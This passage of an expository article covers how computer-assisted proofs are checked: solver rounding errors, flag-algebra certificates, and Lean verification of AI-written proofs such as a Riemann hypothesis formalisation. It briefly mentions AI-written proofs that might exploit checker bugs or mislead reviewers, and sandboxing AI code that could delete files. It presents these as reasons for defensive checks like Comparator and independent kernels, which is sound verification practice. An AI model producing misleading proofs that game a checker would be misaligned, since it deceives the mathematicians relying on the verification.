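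Irrational numbers also make exact certificates harder to produce. If the best bound is 2√2, which no fraction equals, an exact certificate has to use numbers such as a + b√2, where a and b are fractions. More complicated irrationals require more digits from the solver. An exact solution for 24 points on an ordinary sphere seems to require the roots of a cubic equation, and Cohn and colleagues could not round their solution because their method needed more precision than they could manage.

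### Bounding the error instead

In *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*, Jansson, Chaykin and Keil keep the solver's approximate answer and calculate how wrong it could be. They use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds these limits outwards so the true value stays between them.

Suppose S has k rows and its smallest eigenvalue is at least −d, and suppose no eigenvalue of a feasible X exceeds M. Then ⟨S, X⟩ is at least −kdM, so subtracting kdM from the bound makes it rigorous.

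For the quadratic with x between −1 and 1, the largest eigenvalue of [[1, x], [x, x²]] is 1 + x², which is at most 2. The false claim's matrix has two rows and no eigenvalue below −0.00000051. Subtracting 2 × 0.00000051 × 2 from 2.000001 gives a true and proved bound, f(x) ≥ 1.99999896.

This takes little computation compared with running the solver, but it requires a limit M. Without one, y must be exactly feasible. In that case, Jansson and colleagues solve slightly stricter versions of the problem until S has no negative eigenvalue, which may never happen if the original constraints can't be tightened without ruling out every solution. They cite a study that found 32 of 85 problems from a standard test library to be ill-posed, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the data could leave the program or its dual without a feasible solution.

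If the quantity is a whole number, a slightly weak bound may be enough. Dostert, de Laat and Moustrou (2020) recount in *Exact semidefinite programming bounds for packing problems* that Bachoc and Vallentin obtained a numerical bound very close to 183, which was enough to show that a configuration of 183 points was optimal. A rigorous bound of 183.01 rules out 184 points as surely as a bound of 183 does.

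### Convincing wrong values

Solvers can also be wrong by much more than their tolerance. Waki, Nakata and Muramatsu (2012), in *Strange behaviors of interior-point methods for solving semidefinite programming problems*, ran standard solvers on semidefinite programs derived from a simple problem in one variable. The solvers returned an optimum of 1, the minimum of the original problem, but the true optimum of the semidefinite programs was 0.

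The same two values arise if one minimises x subject to x ≥ 0 and x² ≥ 1. The minimum is obviously 1. A sum-of-squares certificate for x ≥ λ may use the constraints, so it has the form

x − λ = σ₀ + σ₁x + σ₂(x² − 1),

where σ₀, σ₁ and σ₂ are sums of squares. A nonzero sum of squares has even degree and a positive leading coefficient, so the highest terms on the right cannot cancel. The left side has degree 1. This forces σ₂ to be zero and σ₀ and σ₁ to be constants, and comparing the two sides gives σ₁ = 1 and λ = −σ₀. So λ is at most 0, and no certificate of this form, however large, proves more than x ≥ 0.

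A solver that returns 1 for this problem gives the right minimum, but its certificate is invalid. Rounding cannot repair the certificate because no valid one exists. This is the reverse of the faulty colouring puzzle, where a valid SAT proof accompanied a false claim.

The solvers may give no warning of such an error. Muramatsu and Waki (2012), in *A Perturbation Theorem on Polynomial Optimization and Its Extensions*, attribute this behaviour to rounding. They prove that, under certain conditions, a polynomial without a sum-of-squares certificate gains one after a tiny change to its coefficients. Rounding makes tiny changes throughout the calculation. Waki and colleagues got the right answer with SDPA-GMP, a solver that calculates with many more digits.

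*In SDP relaxations, inaccurate solvers do robust optimization* (Lasserre and Magron, 2018) discusses the polynomial x²y²(x² + y² − 1) + 1/27. Its minimum is 0, but adding or subtracting a constant never makes it a sum of squares, so the true optimum of the semidefinite program is minus infinity. A standard solver still returned about −0.0001, and its output located all four minimising points to about four digits. Lasserre and Magron suggest treating such output as the correct answer to a slightly different problem. That may well satisfy an engineer whose data are uncertain, but a proof has to be about the original polynomial.

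Kočvara (2026), in *Failure Modes of Interior-Point SDP Solvers on Moment–SOS Hierarchies*, tested solvers on a problem with a known answer: minimise 1 − x² subject to (1 − x²)³ ≥ 0. The minimum is 0. Allowing squares of higher and higher degree gives a sequence of semidefinite programs, called a hierarchy, whose optimal values approach 0 from below. At order ω the exact value is −1/(ω(ω − 2)), which for order 11 is −1/99, or about −0.0101. Seven solvers returned the following:

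| Solver | Value at order 11 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DSDP | −0.0101 | optimal |
| Hypatia | −0.0128 | optimal |
| CSDP | −0.0150 | almost optimal |
| MOSEK | −0.0153 | slow progress |
| Clarabel | −0.0191 | almost optimal |
| COSMO | −0.0469 | optimal |
| SCS | −0.0609 | optimal |

SCS returned a value six times too large in magnitude with a status of optimal. Close agreement between the values of a program and its dual is often taken as a sign of accuracy, but does not guarantee it. Clarabel's two values agreed to every printed digit and were almost twice the correct size. A smooth trend can also mislead. From order 9 to 45, CSDP's values fell steadily towards zero roughly in proportion to 1/ω, whereas the exact values fall like 1/ω². Kočvara calls this "false convergence".

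All the wrong values in the table lie below the true optimum, so they are valid but weak lower bounds. They would mislead someone who wanted to know how fast the hierarchy converges, and Kočvara came across them while studying that question. He also chose problems that are hard for solvers, so the table gives little evidence of how often solvers go wrong on ordinary problems.

### Points on a sphere

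A spherical code is a set of points on a sphere, and it is optimal if no other arrangement of the same number of points keeps the closest two farther apart. Cohn and colleagues proved seven codes optimal, including 56 points in 20 dimensions and 1,050,624 points in 1,024 dimensions.

Let θ be the smallest angle allowed between two points, measured from the centre. The cosine of the angle between two points is their inner product, which is 1 for a point paired with itself and at most cos θ for two different points. The solver searches for a function F of three inner products such that:

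- the sum of F over all ordered triples of points, repeats included, is at least zero for any set of points that respects θ;
- 3F(u, u, 1) ≤ −1 for every inner product u that two different points may have;
- F(u, v, t) ≤ 0 for any inner products that three different points may have.

Building F from positive semidefinite matrices guarantees the condition on the sum, and sum-of-squares certificates prove the other two. Now suppose that N points respect the angle θ. In the sum over triples, the N triples that repeat one point three times contribute N·F(1, 1, 1). Those with exactly two equal points contribute at most −N(N − 1), and those with three different points contribute at most zero. Therefore

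0 ≤ N·F(1, 1, 1) − N(N − 1), and so N ≤ 1 + F(1, 1, 1).

For the code in 20 dimensions, this bound is exactly 56. A bound of 56.0001 would be enough to rule out a 57th point, but Cohn and colleagues needed the exact value to prove that no 56 points have a smallest angle larger than θ. If N equals the bound, every inequality must be an equality, so every inner product u between two different points satisfies 3F(u, u, 1) = −1. That equation has only finitely many solutions. If 56 points had a smallest angle larger than θ, one could shift them slightly in any direction and keep every angle at least θ. Their inner products would then vary continuously, which is impossible if only finitely many values are allowed.

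For this case, the solver took 9 seconds, rounding 0.2 seconds, and the check 0.1 seconds. For the code in 1,024 dimensions, the solver ran for about 61 hours and the check for 52 minutes. Cohn and colleagues also made rounding much faster, cutting the time for the largest case that Dostert and colleagues had handled from eight hours to 30 seconds.

They published the exact data with a verification script. The script checks the linear equations exactly and tests whether the matrices are positive semidefinite using ball arithmetic, a relative of interval arithmetic that stores each number with a limit on its error. A reader who wants to verify the result has to read the script, run it and follow the argument about triples. That reader doesn't have to trust the solver or the rounding program, but still relies on the script, the software it runs on and the mathematical argument.

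### Bounds in quantum theory

Physicists use semidefinite programs to calculate how far quantum theory departs from everyday expectations. In one standard setting, two people each measure one of a pair of particles. One chooses between measurements A₀ and A₁, the other between B₀ and B₁, and every result is 1 or −1. Let ⟨A₀B₀⟩ be the average product of their results when they choose A₀ and B₀. If the particles carried fixed results for every measurement from the start, the quantity

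⟨A₀B₀⟩ + ⟨A₀B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₀⟩ − ⟨A₁B₁⟩

could not exceed 2. This is the CHSH inequality, named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Quantum theory allows values up to 2√2, or about 2.828427124746.

Naceur and colleagues ran MOSEK, a widely used commercial solver, on this problem and got an upper bound of 2.828427124717. That is too low by about 0.00000000003, so the bound is false. No experiment could detect so small a difference, but people would wrongly take the number as proof that the true value cannot be higher.

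The same thing often happened when they tried a catalogue of 88 similar inequalities. At the second level of the hierarchy, they compared 20 of the solver's bounds with the exact maximum, and 6 were too low. At the third level, 26 of 66 were too low. For most of these inequalities, the exact optimum of the semidefinite program equals the true maximum, so even a tiny downward error makes the bound false.

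After rounding and projecting, Naceur and colleagues raise the bound by the size of the most negative eigenvalue times the number of rows in the matrix, much as Jansson and colleagues subtract kdM. This correction is rigorous because every measurement squares to 1, which limits how much a negative eigenvalue can affect the bound. All the repaired bounds were valid. A large correction does not prove that the solver's original bound was false, since the projection may have caused the negative eigenvalue.

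The correction can also cancel the benefit of a larger calculation. For a variant of CHSH that is especially hard for solvers, MOSEK's bounds were false at every level tested above the fourth. The corrected bounds were all valid, and they improved up to the seventh level, then got worse because the matrices had grown so large.

Rigour matters more when other calculations depend on the result. To study chains of interacting magnetic particles, physicists first bound the lowest possible energy and then use that bound as a constraint when they calculate other properties. If the bound is false, the constraint may exclude the true state, and every later result may be wrong. Naceur and colleagues therefore certified the bound first. In one such calculation, the solver stopped before reaching the optimum, at a matrix with only positive eigenvalues. This left some slack, which they used to prove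 a tighter bound than the solver had reported.

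## What must be checked in a flag-algebra proof?

A graph is a set of points, or vertices, with edges joining some pairs. Many problems in graph theory ask how common one small pattern can be in a very large graph that avoids another. No program can go through all large graphs, but flag algebras, a method that Alexander Razborov published in 2007, reduce such a problem to a finite list of inequalities about small graphs. A semidefinite-programming solver then looks for matrices that satisfy the inequalities. A checker must confirm that the matrices are exactly positive semidefinite, as with any semidefinite-programming bound, and that a program correctly listed the small graphs and counted the patterns in them. There may be thousands or millions of counts.

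### Mantel's theorem

The edge density of a graph is the number of edges divided by the number of pairs of vertices. Mantel proved in 1907 that a large graph without triangles has an edge density of at most about 1/2.

Three vertices that do not form a triangle have zero, one or two edges between them, so their edge density is 0, 1/3 or 2/3. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the fractions of triples of each kind in a large triangle-free graph G. The edge density of G is the average over its triples, p₁/3 + 2p₂/3. This is at most 2/3, but that bound is too weak because triples overlap, and G can't have two edges in every triple.

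Flags capture some of this overlap. A type is a small graph whose vertices are all labelled, and a flag is a graph that contains a labelled copy of the type and usually some unlabelled vertices. Mantel's theorem needs only the type with a single vertex, u, and two flags, each with one unlabelled vertex that is either joined to u by an edge or not. The density of a flag is the probability that a random vertex of G, together with u, forms that flag. If u has edges to a fraction d of the other vertices, the "joined" flag has density d and the "not joined" flag has density 1 − d.

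The product of two flags is the probability that, of two different random vertices, the first forms the first flag and the second forms the second. In a large graph this is almost the same as multiplying the two densities, because two independent choices rarely land on the same vertex. The square of "not joined minus joined" is therefore almost (1 − 2d)², which is never negative. To calculate it from triples, take u and two other vertices. Score +1 if u has edges to both or to neither, and −1 if it has an edge to only one. The last step is to remove the label by averaging over the three vertices that could be u:

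- With no edges, every choice of u scores +1, so the average is 1.
- With one edge, the isolated vertex scores +1 and each end of the edge scores −1, so the average is −1/3.
- With two edges, the middle vertex scores +1 and the two ends score −1, so the average is again −1/3.

The certificate is the matrix Q = ½[[1, −1], [−1, 1]]. Its rows and columns stand for "not joined" and "joined", and each entry is the score for that combination, so Q gives half of the scores above. Adding them to the edge densities gives the following totals:

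| Graph on three vertices | Edge density | Half the averaged square | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| no edges | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| one edge | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/6 |
| two edges | 2/3 | −1/6 | 1/2 |

In the limit of large graphs, the averaged square is never negative, so the edge density of G is at most p₀/2 + p₁/6 + p₂/2. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, this sum is at most 1/2, the largest total in the table.

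For a graph with n vertices, the error is small. Two independent choices would pick the same vertex with probability 1/(n − 1), and such a pair always scores +1. Leaving these pairs out lowers the average score to −1/(n − 2) at worst, so the edge density is at most 1/2 + 1/(2(n − 2)). For example, a triangle-free graph with 100 vertices has at most 2,500 edges. A graph made of two groups of 50 vertices, with edges between all pairs from different groups and none within a group, has exactly 2,500 edges and no triangle.

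The same scores can be used for other problems. *Lecture 14 (summary)*, a course handout, asks what fraction of the triples in any large graph must have either no edges or all three. Triangles are now allowed, and they too have an average score of 1. The quantity to be bounded is 1 for triples with zero or three edges and 0 for triples with one or two. Subtracting three-quarters of the averaged square leaves 1/4 in all four cases, so the fraction is at least 1/4 in the limit. A solver finds the three-quarters by treating the matrix entries as unknowns, with one linear condition for each small graph and the requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite.

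A flag-algebra certificate proves only a bound. To show that the bound is exact, mathematicians also need a construction that attains it, like the two groups of 50, and they usually find one by hand. Parczyk, Pokutta and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Computer-Assisted Proofs in Extremal Combinatorics*, used search heuristics instead. In one problem, they tried to minimize the combined density of two patterns in a graph, three vertices with no edges between them and four vertices with all six edges. The search produced a construction from a 27-vertex graph, for which the two densities add up to 689/6561. A matching flag-algebra bound proved that no better construction exists, which the search alone could not guarantee.

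### Four things to recompute

Mantel's theorem is small enough to show how each part of a check could fail.

The list of small graphs must be complete. If someone leaves out the graph with two edges, the largest edge density on the list is 1/3, and the calculation wrongly gives 1/3 as an upper bound, even without using any square. Including a graph that does not belong, such as the triangle, can only weaken the bound.

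The tables of densities must be correct. If a program records the average score for two edges as −1 instead of −1/3, adding a quarter of the square gives totals of 1/4, 1/4 and 5/12, the largest of which is a false bound.

Each matrix must be positive semidefinite. The matrix [[1/4, −1/2], [−1/2, 1/4]] is not, because vᵀQv is −1/2 for v = (1, 1). It gives totals of 1/4, 1/12 and 5/12, and so the same false bound, even though the table is correct.

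Finally, every graph on the list must satisfy its inequality, since the bound is the largest total and one overlooked graph could exceed it.

The list and the tables are part of the encoding. If either is wrong, the theorem can be false even if the matrices and inequalities pass an exact test, as with the colouring puzzle whose formula contained an extra clause.

### Flagmatic and FlagAlgebraToolbox

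For years, the usual tool for such proofs was Flagmatic, a program by E. R. Vaughan whose version 1.5 dates from 2012. It fixes the size of the small graphs, generates the flags, runs a solver and converts the answer into exact fractions. *Formalizing Flag Algebras in Lean* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tables for one famous problem contain thousands of entries, so people cannot realistically check such certificates by hand, and that Flagmatic does not produce a proof for a proof assistant. Doubtful readers could rerun Flagmatic or write their own checker, but either way they had to trust a program's list of graphs and its tables.

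*FlagAlgebraToolbox* (Bodnár, 2026) describes a newer package that extends the mathematics software SageMath, and proves the upper bound in Mantel's theorem with a six-line script. The script defines a triangle and an edge, excludes the triangle, optimises, prints the bound and resets. The package can save a certificate and verify it later, and researchers who use it have published their certificates alongside their papers. But the verification function belongs to the same package, so a fault in the code that lists graphs or calculates densities could affect both the search and the check.

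The script also shows how easily someone could prove a bound for the wrong problem. An exclusion remains until the user resets the package, so one left over from an earlier calculation would restrict the next result to fewer graphs without warning. Graphs in the package are also "induced", meaning any edge the user doesn't list must be absent, so excluding the three-vertex graph with two edges still allows triangles. To exclude both, the user must list both or define a pattern in which the third edge is optional.

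Larger graphs generally give better bounds, but the computation needed grows rapidly. Nobody knows the greatest possible density of the four-vertex path, for example. The best construction gives about 0.2014. Bodnár's script gets an upper bound of about 0.2136 from graphs with six vertices, and graphs with eight vertices bring it down to 0.2045.

### Seven bounds in Lean

Jeong and colleagues moved the list and the tables into the proof assistant Lean. They defined flags, densities, the product and the averaging over labels, and proved Razborov's main theorems about them. Definitions that suit such proofs often can't be run as programs, so the team also wrote versions that Lean can run and proved that the two agree.

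A user states the desired bound and names a certificate file from Flagmatic. A program then reads the file and assembles a proof for Lean to check. Neither the file nor this program needs to be trusted. Lean recomputes the density tables and checks a proof that the list includes every graph of the given size that avoids the forbidden pattern, up to relabelling of vertices. It also tests each matrix with an exact LDLᵀ factorisation and confirms that no total exceeds the bound. The proof fails if a matrix is wrong, the bound is too low, or the certificate is for a different forbidden graph.

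They verified seven certificates this way on a desktop computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. In the table, K₄ and K₅ are the graphs with four and five vertices in which every pair is joined. The density facts are the entries for products of two flags.

| Forbidden graph | Density of | Upper bound | Density facts | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| triangle | edges | 1/2 | 15 | 16 s | 2.4 GB |
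| triangle | three-vertex paths | 3/4 | 15 | 16 s | 2.4 GB |
| triangle | four-cycles | 3/8 | 210 | 76 s | 8.1 GB |
| K₄ | edges | 2/3 | 390 | 133 s | 11.2 GB |
| triangle | five-cycles | 24/625 | 2,832 | 44 min | 42.3 GB |
| K₅ | edges | 3/4 | 10,332 | 26 min | 29.5 GB |
| five-cycle | edges | 1/2 | 8,172 | 18 min | 26.7 GB |

Most of these bounds also have classical proofs and serve mainly as tests. The exception is the fifth, the Erdős pentagon theorem, whose published proofs rely on flag algebras. It bounds how many five-cycles a triangle-free graph can contain. The certificate shows that, in the limit of large graphs, at most 24/625 (3.84 percent) of all five-vertex sets form a five-cycle.

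Jeong and colleagues also proved in Lean that this bound is the best possible. They replaced each vertex of a pentagon with a group of n vertices and joined two vertices whenever their groups were neighbours in the pentagon. Picking one vertex from each group gives n⁵ five-cycles, which make up at least 5!/5⁵ = 24/625 of all five-vertex sets for every n. As far as they know, no one had previously formalised the theorem in a proof assistant.

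The two certificates with the most density facts were at first too slow for the kernel to check. Lean could check them only by compiling the calculation into machine code, so readers had to trust Lean's compiler as well. The team removed this dependence by storing each graph as a single whole number, with one binary digit for each pair of vertices, because the kernel handles numbers much faster than sets of edges. The pentagon proof still uses the older representation, which helps explain why it takes the longest to check even though it needs far fewer facts.

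The new representation also makes it practical to prove the list complete by brute force. For each of the 1,024 ways to draw edges among five named vertices, the proof contains a renaming of the vertices that gives a graph on the list. An unverified script found the renamings and the kernel only checks them, so they are small certificates within the larger proof.

Much of the human effort went into steps that mathematicians hardly notice on paper:

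- Flags do not depend on the names of their vertices, so every calculation that starts from a graph with named vertices needs a proof that renaming them makes no difference.
- The product of two flags is obviously the same in either order. In Lean, the two orders have different data types, and the team needed an extra lemma to identify them.
- Lean can construct the list of a finite set's elements in several ways and may not recognise two such lists as interchangeable, which breaks otherwise simple proofs about counting.

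The development has 75,740 lines, though nearly half of them concern a separate theoretical question about how to treat forbidden graphs. A reader who trusts Lean needs to judge only whether the final statement of each theorem means what it should. To make this easier, each file ends with a version of the bound that gives the graph to be counted as an explicit list of edges and does not use the thousands of names the software generated.

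Other formalisations leave more to trust. Jeong and colleagues mention a concurrent Lean project on a variant of the method for graphs with few edges. Lean checks the project's new bounds, but some of them rely on a named assumption for the step from the semidefinite-programming certificate.

### The tetrahedron bound

All seven certificates use graphs with at most five vertices. A much larger certificate concerns a problem that Pál Turán posed in 1941. In a 3-uniform hypergraph, each edge joins three vertices instead of two, and four vertices form a tetrahedron if all four of their triples are edges. Turán asked how many edges such a hypergraph can have without containing a tetrahedron.

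Turán's construction divides the vertices into three equal groups arranged in a circle. Its edges are all triples with one vertex in each group, and all triples with two vertices in one group and the third in the next. This gives an edge density of 2/9 + 1/3 = 5/9, or about 0.5556, and Turán conjectured that no tetrahedron-free hypergraph has a higher density in the limit. Paul Erdős offered $500 for solving this or any other case of the more general problem.

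In 1999, the best upper bound on the Turán density of the tetrahedron was 0.5936. Flag algebras on six vertices lowered it to 0.561666, and Rahil Baber and John Talbot published an exact verification. The proof has a separate inequality for each of the 964 tetrahedron-free hypergraphs on six vertices, so in practice readers again relied on a program. Baber later reached 0.5615. *A New Upper Bound for the Turán Density of the Tetrahedron* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, September 2026) proved a bound just below 0.557789, which closes about 62 percent of the gap between Baber's bound and 5/9.

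The certificate uses the 1,295,600 hypergraphs on seven vertices that contain no tetrahedron. It has 23 blocks, each consisting of a type, a list of flags and a matrix. The largest block has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 flags, because its type is five labelled vertices with no edges, and a sixth vertex can form an edge with any of the ten pairs among them. The certificate gives vectors v for each matrix rather than its entries, and the matrix is the sum of the terms vvᵀ. Every such sum is positive semidefinite, so the checker does not have to test for this property. The 780 vectors contain 326,557 integers in total.

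Unlike the proof of Mantel's theorem, this proof also uses the fact that in a tetrahedron-free hypergraph with the greatest possible density, almost all vertices must lie in about the same number of edges. Otherwise one could raise the density without creating a tetrahedron by replacing vertices that lie in few edges with copies of vertices that lie in many. The variance of the number of edges at each vertex, suitably scaled, is therefore zero in the limit, and the certificate can add any multiple of it, positive or negative. The resulting inequality holds for the densest tetrahedron-free hypergraphs, so the bound holds for all tetrahedron-free hypergraphs. A program that only tests the inequalities does not check this argument.

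Finding the certificate was difficult, although how it was found does not affect whether the bound is true. When Jeong and colleagues ran a standard semidefinite-programming solver on the full problem for an hour, the best bound they could verify was 0.617, worse than the one from 1999. They got a much better bound by solving a sequence of smaller linear programs, adding inequalities and vectors as needed. The search took almost 14 hours on a desktop computer, and rounding the result to fractions weakened the bound by less than 0.0000001.

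The check of the inequalities started with the 964 hypergraphs on six vertices, added a seventh vertex to each, and tried all 32,768 ways to choose the edges that contain it. This left 13,051,375 hypergraphs without a tetrahedron. Each of the 1,295,600 seven-vertex hypergraphs appears among them, because removing a vertex from it leaves one of the 964. Most appear several times, but repetition can't change the largest total. Multiplying every total by 322,560,000,000,000,000 makes it a whole number, so the check involves no rounding. The largest of these numbers is 179,920,412,317,534,044, and dividing it by the multiplier gives the bound.

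Two programs did this calculation and agreed on both the maximum and the hypergraph that attains it. One reuses code from the search and the other is separate, but both use the same table for the six-vertex hypergraphs' contribution to each total. An error in that table would have affected both programs, so their agreement supports only the seven-vertex part of the calculation.

The Lean proof covers the table as well. It checks all 1,048,576 ways to choose edges among six vertices to show that the six-vertex list is complete, and it proves that the extensions cover every case on seven. It also proves that the whole numbers in the calculation are the right ones for the flag-algebra argument, including the argument about variance. It does not use the results of the other two programs. Two AI coding agents assisted the team. Claude Code helped extend the flag-algebra library from graphs to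 hypergraphs, and Codex helped formalise the certificate. Lean checks any proofs that these agents wrote.

Lean's kernel checks most of this proof directly, but the team used compiled code for the large finite computations, including the lists and all the inequalities, as they had at first for the two largest graph certificates. Anyone who relies on the formal proof must therefore trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Someone unwilling to trust the compiler can run the two other programs, but would then have to check the shared table and the mathematical argument separately.

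## What does "checked in Lean" establish?

The tetrahedron bound is one of many results now described as "checked in Lean". The phrase has become common because AI systems can turn a written proof into a formal one, a process called autoformalisation. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about twenty person-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

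Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, had begun a five-year project to formalise the same theorem in 2024. On 12 November 2026 he published a guide to the phrase on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It tells readers to ask four questions about any Lean code, particularly code that an AI system wrote. Nine days later the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, applied all four to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In short, the questions are:

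- Does the formal statement match the claim in words?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove that statement?
- Is the proof valid?

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, separates "honest" proofs, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the malicious group. This classification guides how to check the proofs and doesn't depend on evidence that AI systems usually cheat.

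### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Fermat's Last Theorem says that when n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Buzzard gives a Lean definition that looks like this theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

The definition says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The definition still compiles, since Lean doesn't require the statement to be true. But a proof of it can't compile, so anyone who tried to prove it would soon find the mistake.

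As with the encoding of a SAT problem, a mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the claim easier to prove. If someone excludes the zeros but types n = 3 instead of n ≥ 3, the statement covers only cubes, which Euler dealt with in the eighteenth century. Lean would accept a proof of this weaker statement, even under the name Fermat's Last Theorem.

An expert can judge one line at a glance, but only if the words in it have trustworthy definitions. People have carefully checked Mathlib's more than 100,000 definitions, but it still lacks many that research mathematics needs. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

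His other example is the classification of the finite simple groups, which lists all the finite groups that can't be broken down into smaller ones. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of this theorem. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, compared with the 230 or so lines of definitions a reader needed to judge for the four colour theorem. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He writes that the fact that Axiom's code proves the statement is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

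The proof is evidence that the definitions are correct. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition loose enough to let in extra groups, because that would make the theorem weaker and the proof would still work.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

Some Lean code does not attempt to state the main claim. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers with new results across mathematics. Its models spent an average of three hours on each, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). In his Xena post, Buzzard says in one place that "around 45%" of the papers came with Lean code and in another that 290 did, which is 40 percent.

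For about 38 of the 290 papers, or one in eight, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem, so "comes with Lean code" does not always mean that Lean has checked the main result. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove, without restrictions, Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but which is not the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed that the code stated every paper's main theorem. It had published some code with each paper, and Buzzard's impression is that it did so while some of the formalisations were incomplete.

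OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the Lean code kept errors out. About 60 percent of the papers had no Lean code, so three papers picked at random would all lack it about one time in five. The evidence is even weaker if the same error affected all three.

When Buzzard wrote, nobody had systematically tested the whole release against the four questions. He had no reason to think any of the tests would fail, and anyone with the time and a large enough computer could run them.

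### Does the code compile?

When Lean compiles a file, it fills in the details the author left out, builds a proof of each theorem and passes it to the kernel. An error at any point stops the process. A file can compile without a complete proof, because an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing argument, and Lean then accepts the theorem with a warning. An author can also add an axiom that assumes whatever is hard to prove.

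A small project compiles in minutes on a laptop. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because code from an AI system could in theory delete his files. The computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

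Few mathematicians own such a machine, so for the largest proofs most of them have to rely on someone else's word even for this step. In this case, the person who checked had to borrow the hardware from the company whose work he was checking. The Riemann proof was longer, but dozens of people reported compiling it, and they all got the same file.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof in Lean, with 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Fukui recounts that the proof came with a four-page note but no paper, because Alpöge had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument and did not want to post an enormous unreadable document.

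The first of Buzzard's questions was easy to answer because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it sixteen months earlier. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. This time it helps that Lean's natural numbers include 0, since n = 0 excludes the zero at −2, which would otherwise make the statement false. The condition on s = 1 is a precaution, because the zeta function has no finite value there but every function in Lean must return some value at every point.

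So nobody had to judge a statement written by the people who wanted to prove it. That left the third question, whether the theorem at the end of 17 million lines is the same statement. A line of code can look exactly like Mathlib's but mean something else if a definition elsewhere in the project changes what one of its words means.

The program Comparator tests for this. According to its page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, it takes two files and a list of the axioms that the user allows in the proof. The challenge file states the theorem with "sorry" as its proof, and the solution file contains the submitted work. For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's code could affect its meaning. Comparator and an independent tool confirmed that the two statements match.

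*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks Sutherland ran at MIT on the day of the release. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which nearly all of Mathlib also uses. The first is the axiom of choice, the second makes two statements equal when each implies the other, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal. The Mathlib files he used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

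For the fourth question, Sutherland exported the finished proof to a single file of 61.6 gigabytes. The export is plain data, so any malicious code in the original project could not interfere with the programs that check it. By the end of the day four checkers had accepted the proof:

| Checker | What it is | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | Lean's official kernel, run separately | accepted all 175,187 modules |
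| nanoda | independent kernel in the language Rust | accepted the export in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | kernel with a machine-checked proof of its own | accepted the export in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | kernel written in Lean | accepted all modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a step limit |

The latest version of Lean came with older builds of two checkers, con-leche and its sister program con-ron. These builds neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it contains a kind of data type that they did not support. A newer build of con-leche did support it, and by the next day con-ron had also accepted the proof.

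The con-leche run used about three and a half hours of processor time, whereas converting and checking the proof of Schur's puzzle took 36 years. Anyone with 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche run. On 21 November, a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof are correct. The Riemann hypothesis is proved, and so is the corresponding statement for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions.

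A rewrite that appeared on 25 November proves the same theorems in 112,827 lines, about 1/150 of the original length, and six kernels had accepted it by the next day. A shorter proof is easier to study and takes less work to check. But the rewrite doesn't help answer the first question, because the statement is still Mathlib's one sentence.

A valid Lean proof also depends on Lean's logic. Earlier work showed that this logic is consistent exactly when the standard axioms of set theory are consistent together with the assumption that infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals" exist. These are infinite sizes too large to reach by the usual operations on smaller sets, and the standard axioms can't prove that any exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean's logic and set theory with this assumption also prove the same theorems about whole numbers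 and sets of whole numbers.

If the Riemann hypothesis were proved in Lean, it would be true as long as Lean's logic is consistent, whether or not one accepts inaccessible cardinals. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers that a finite calculation would refute if it were false. Lean's logic would contradict itself if it proved a statement that such a calculation refuted.

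### Faults in the kernel

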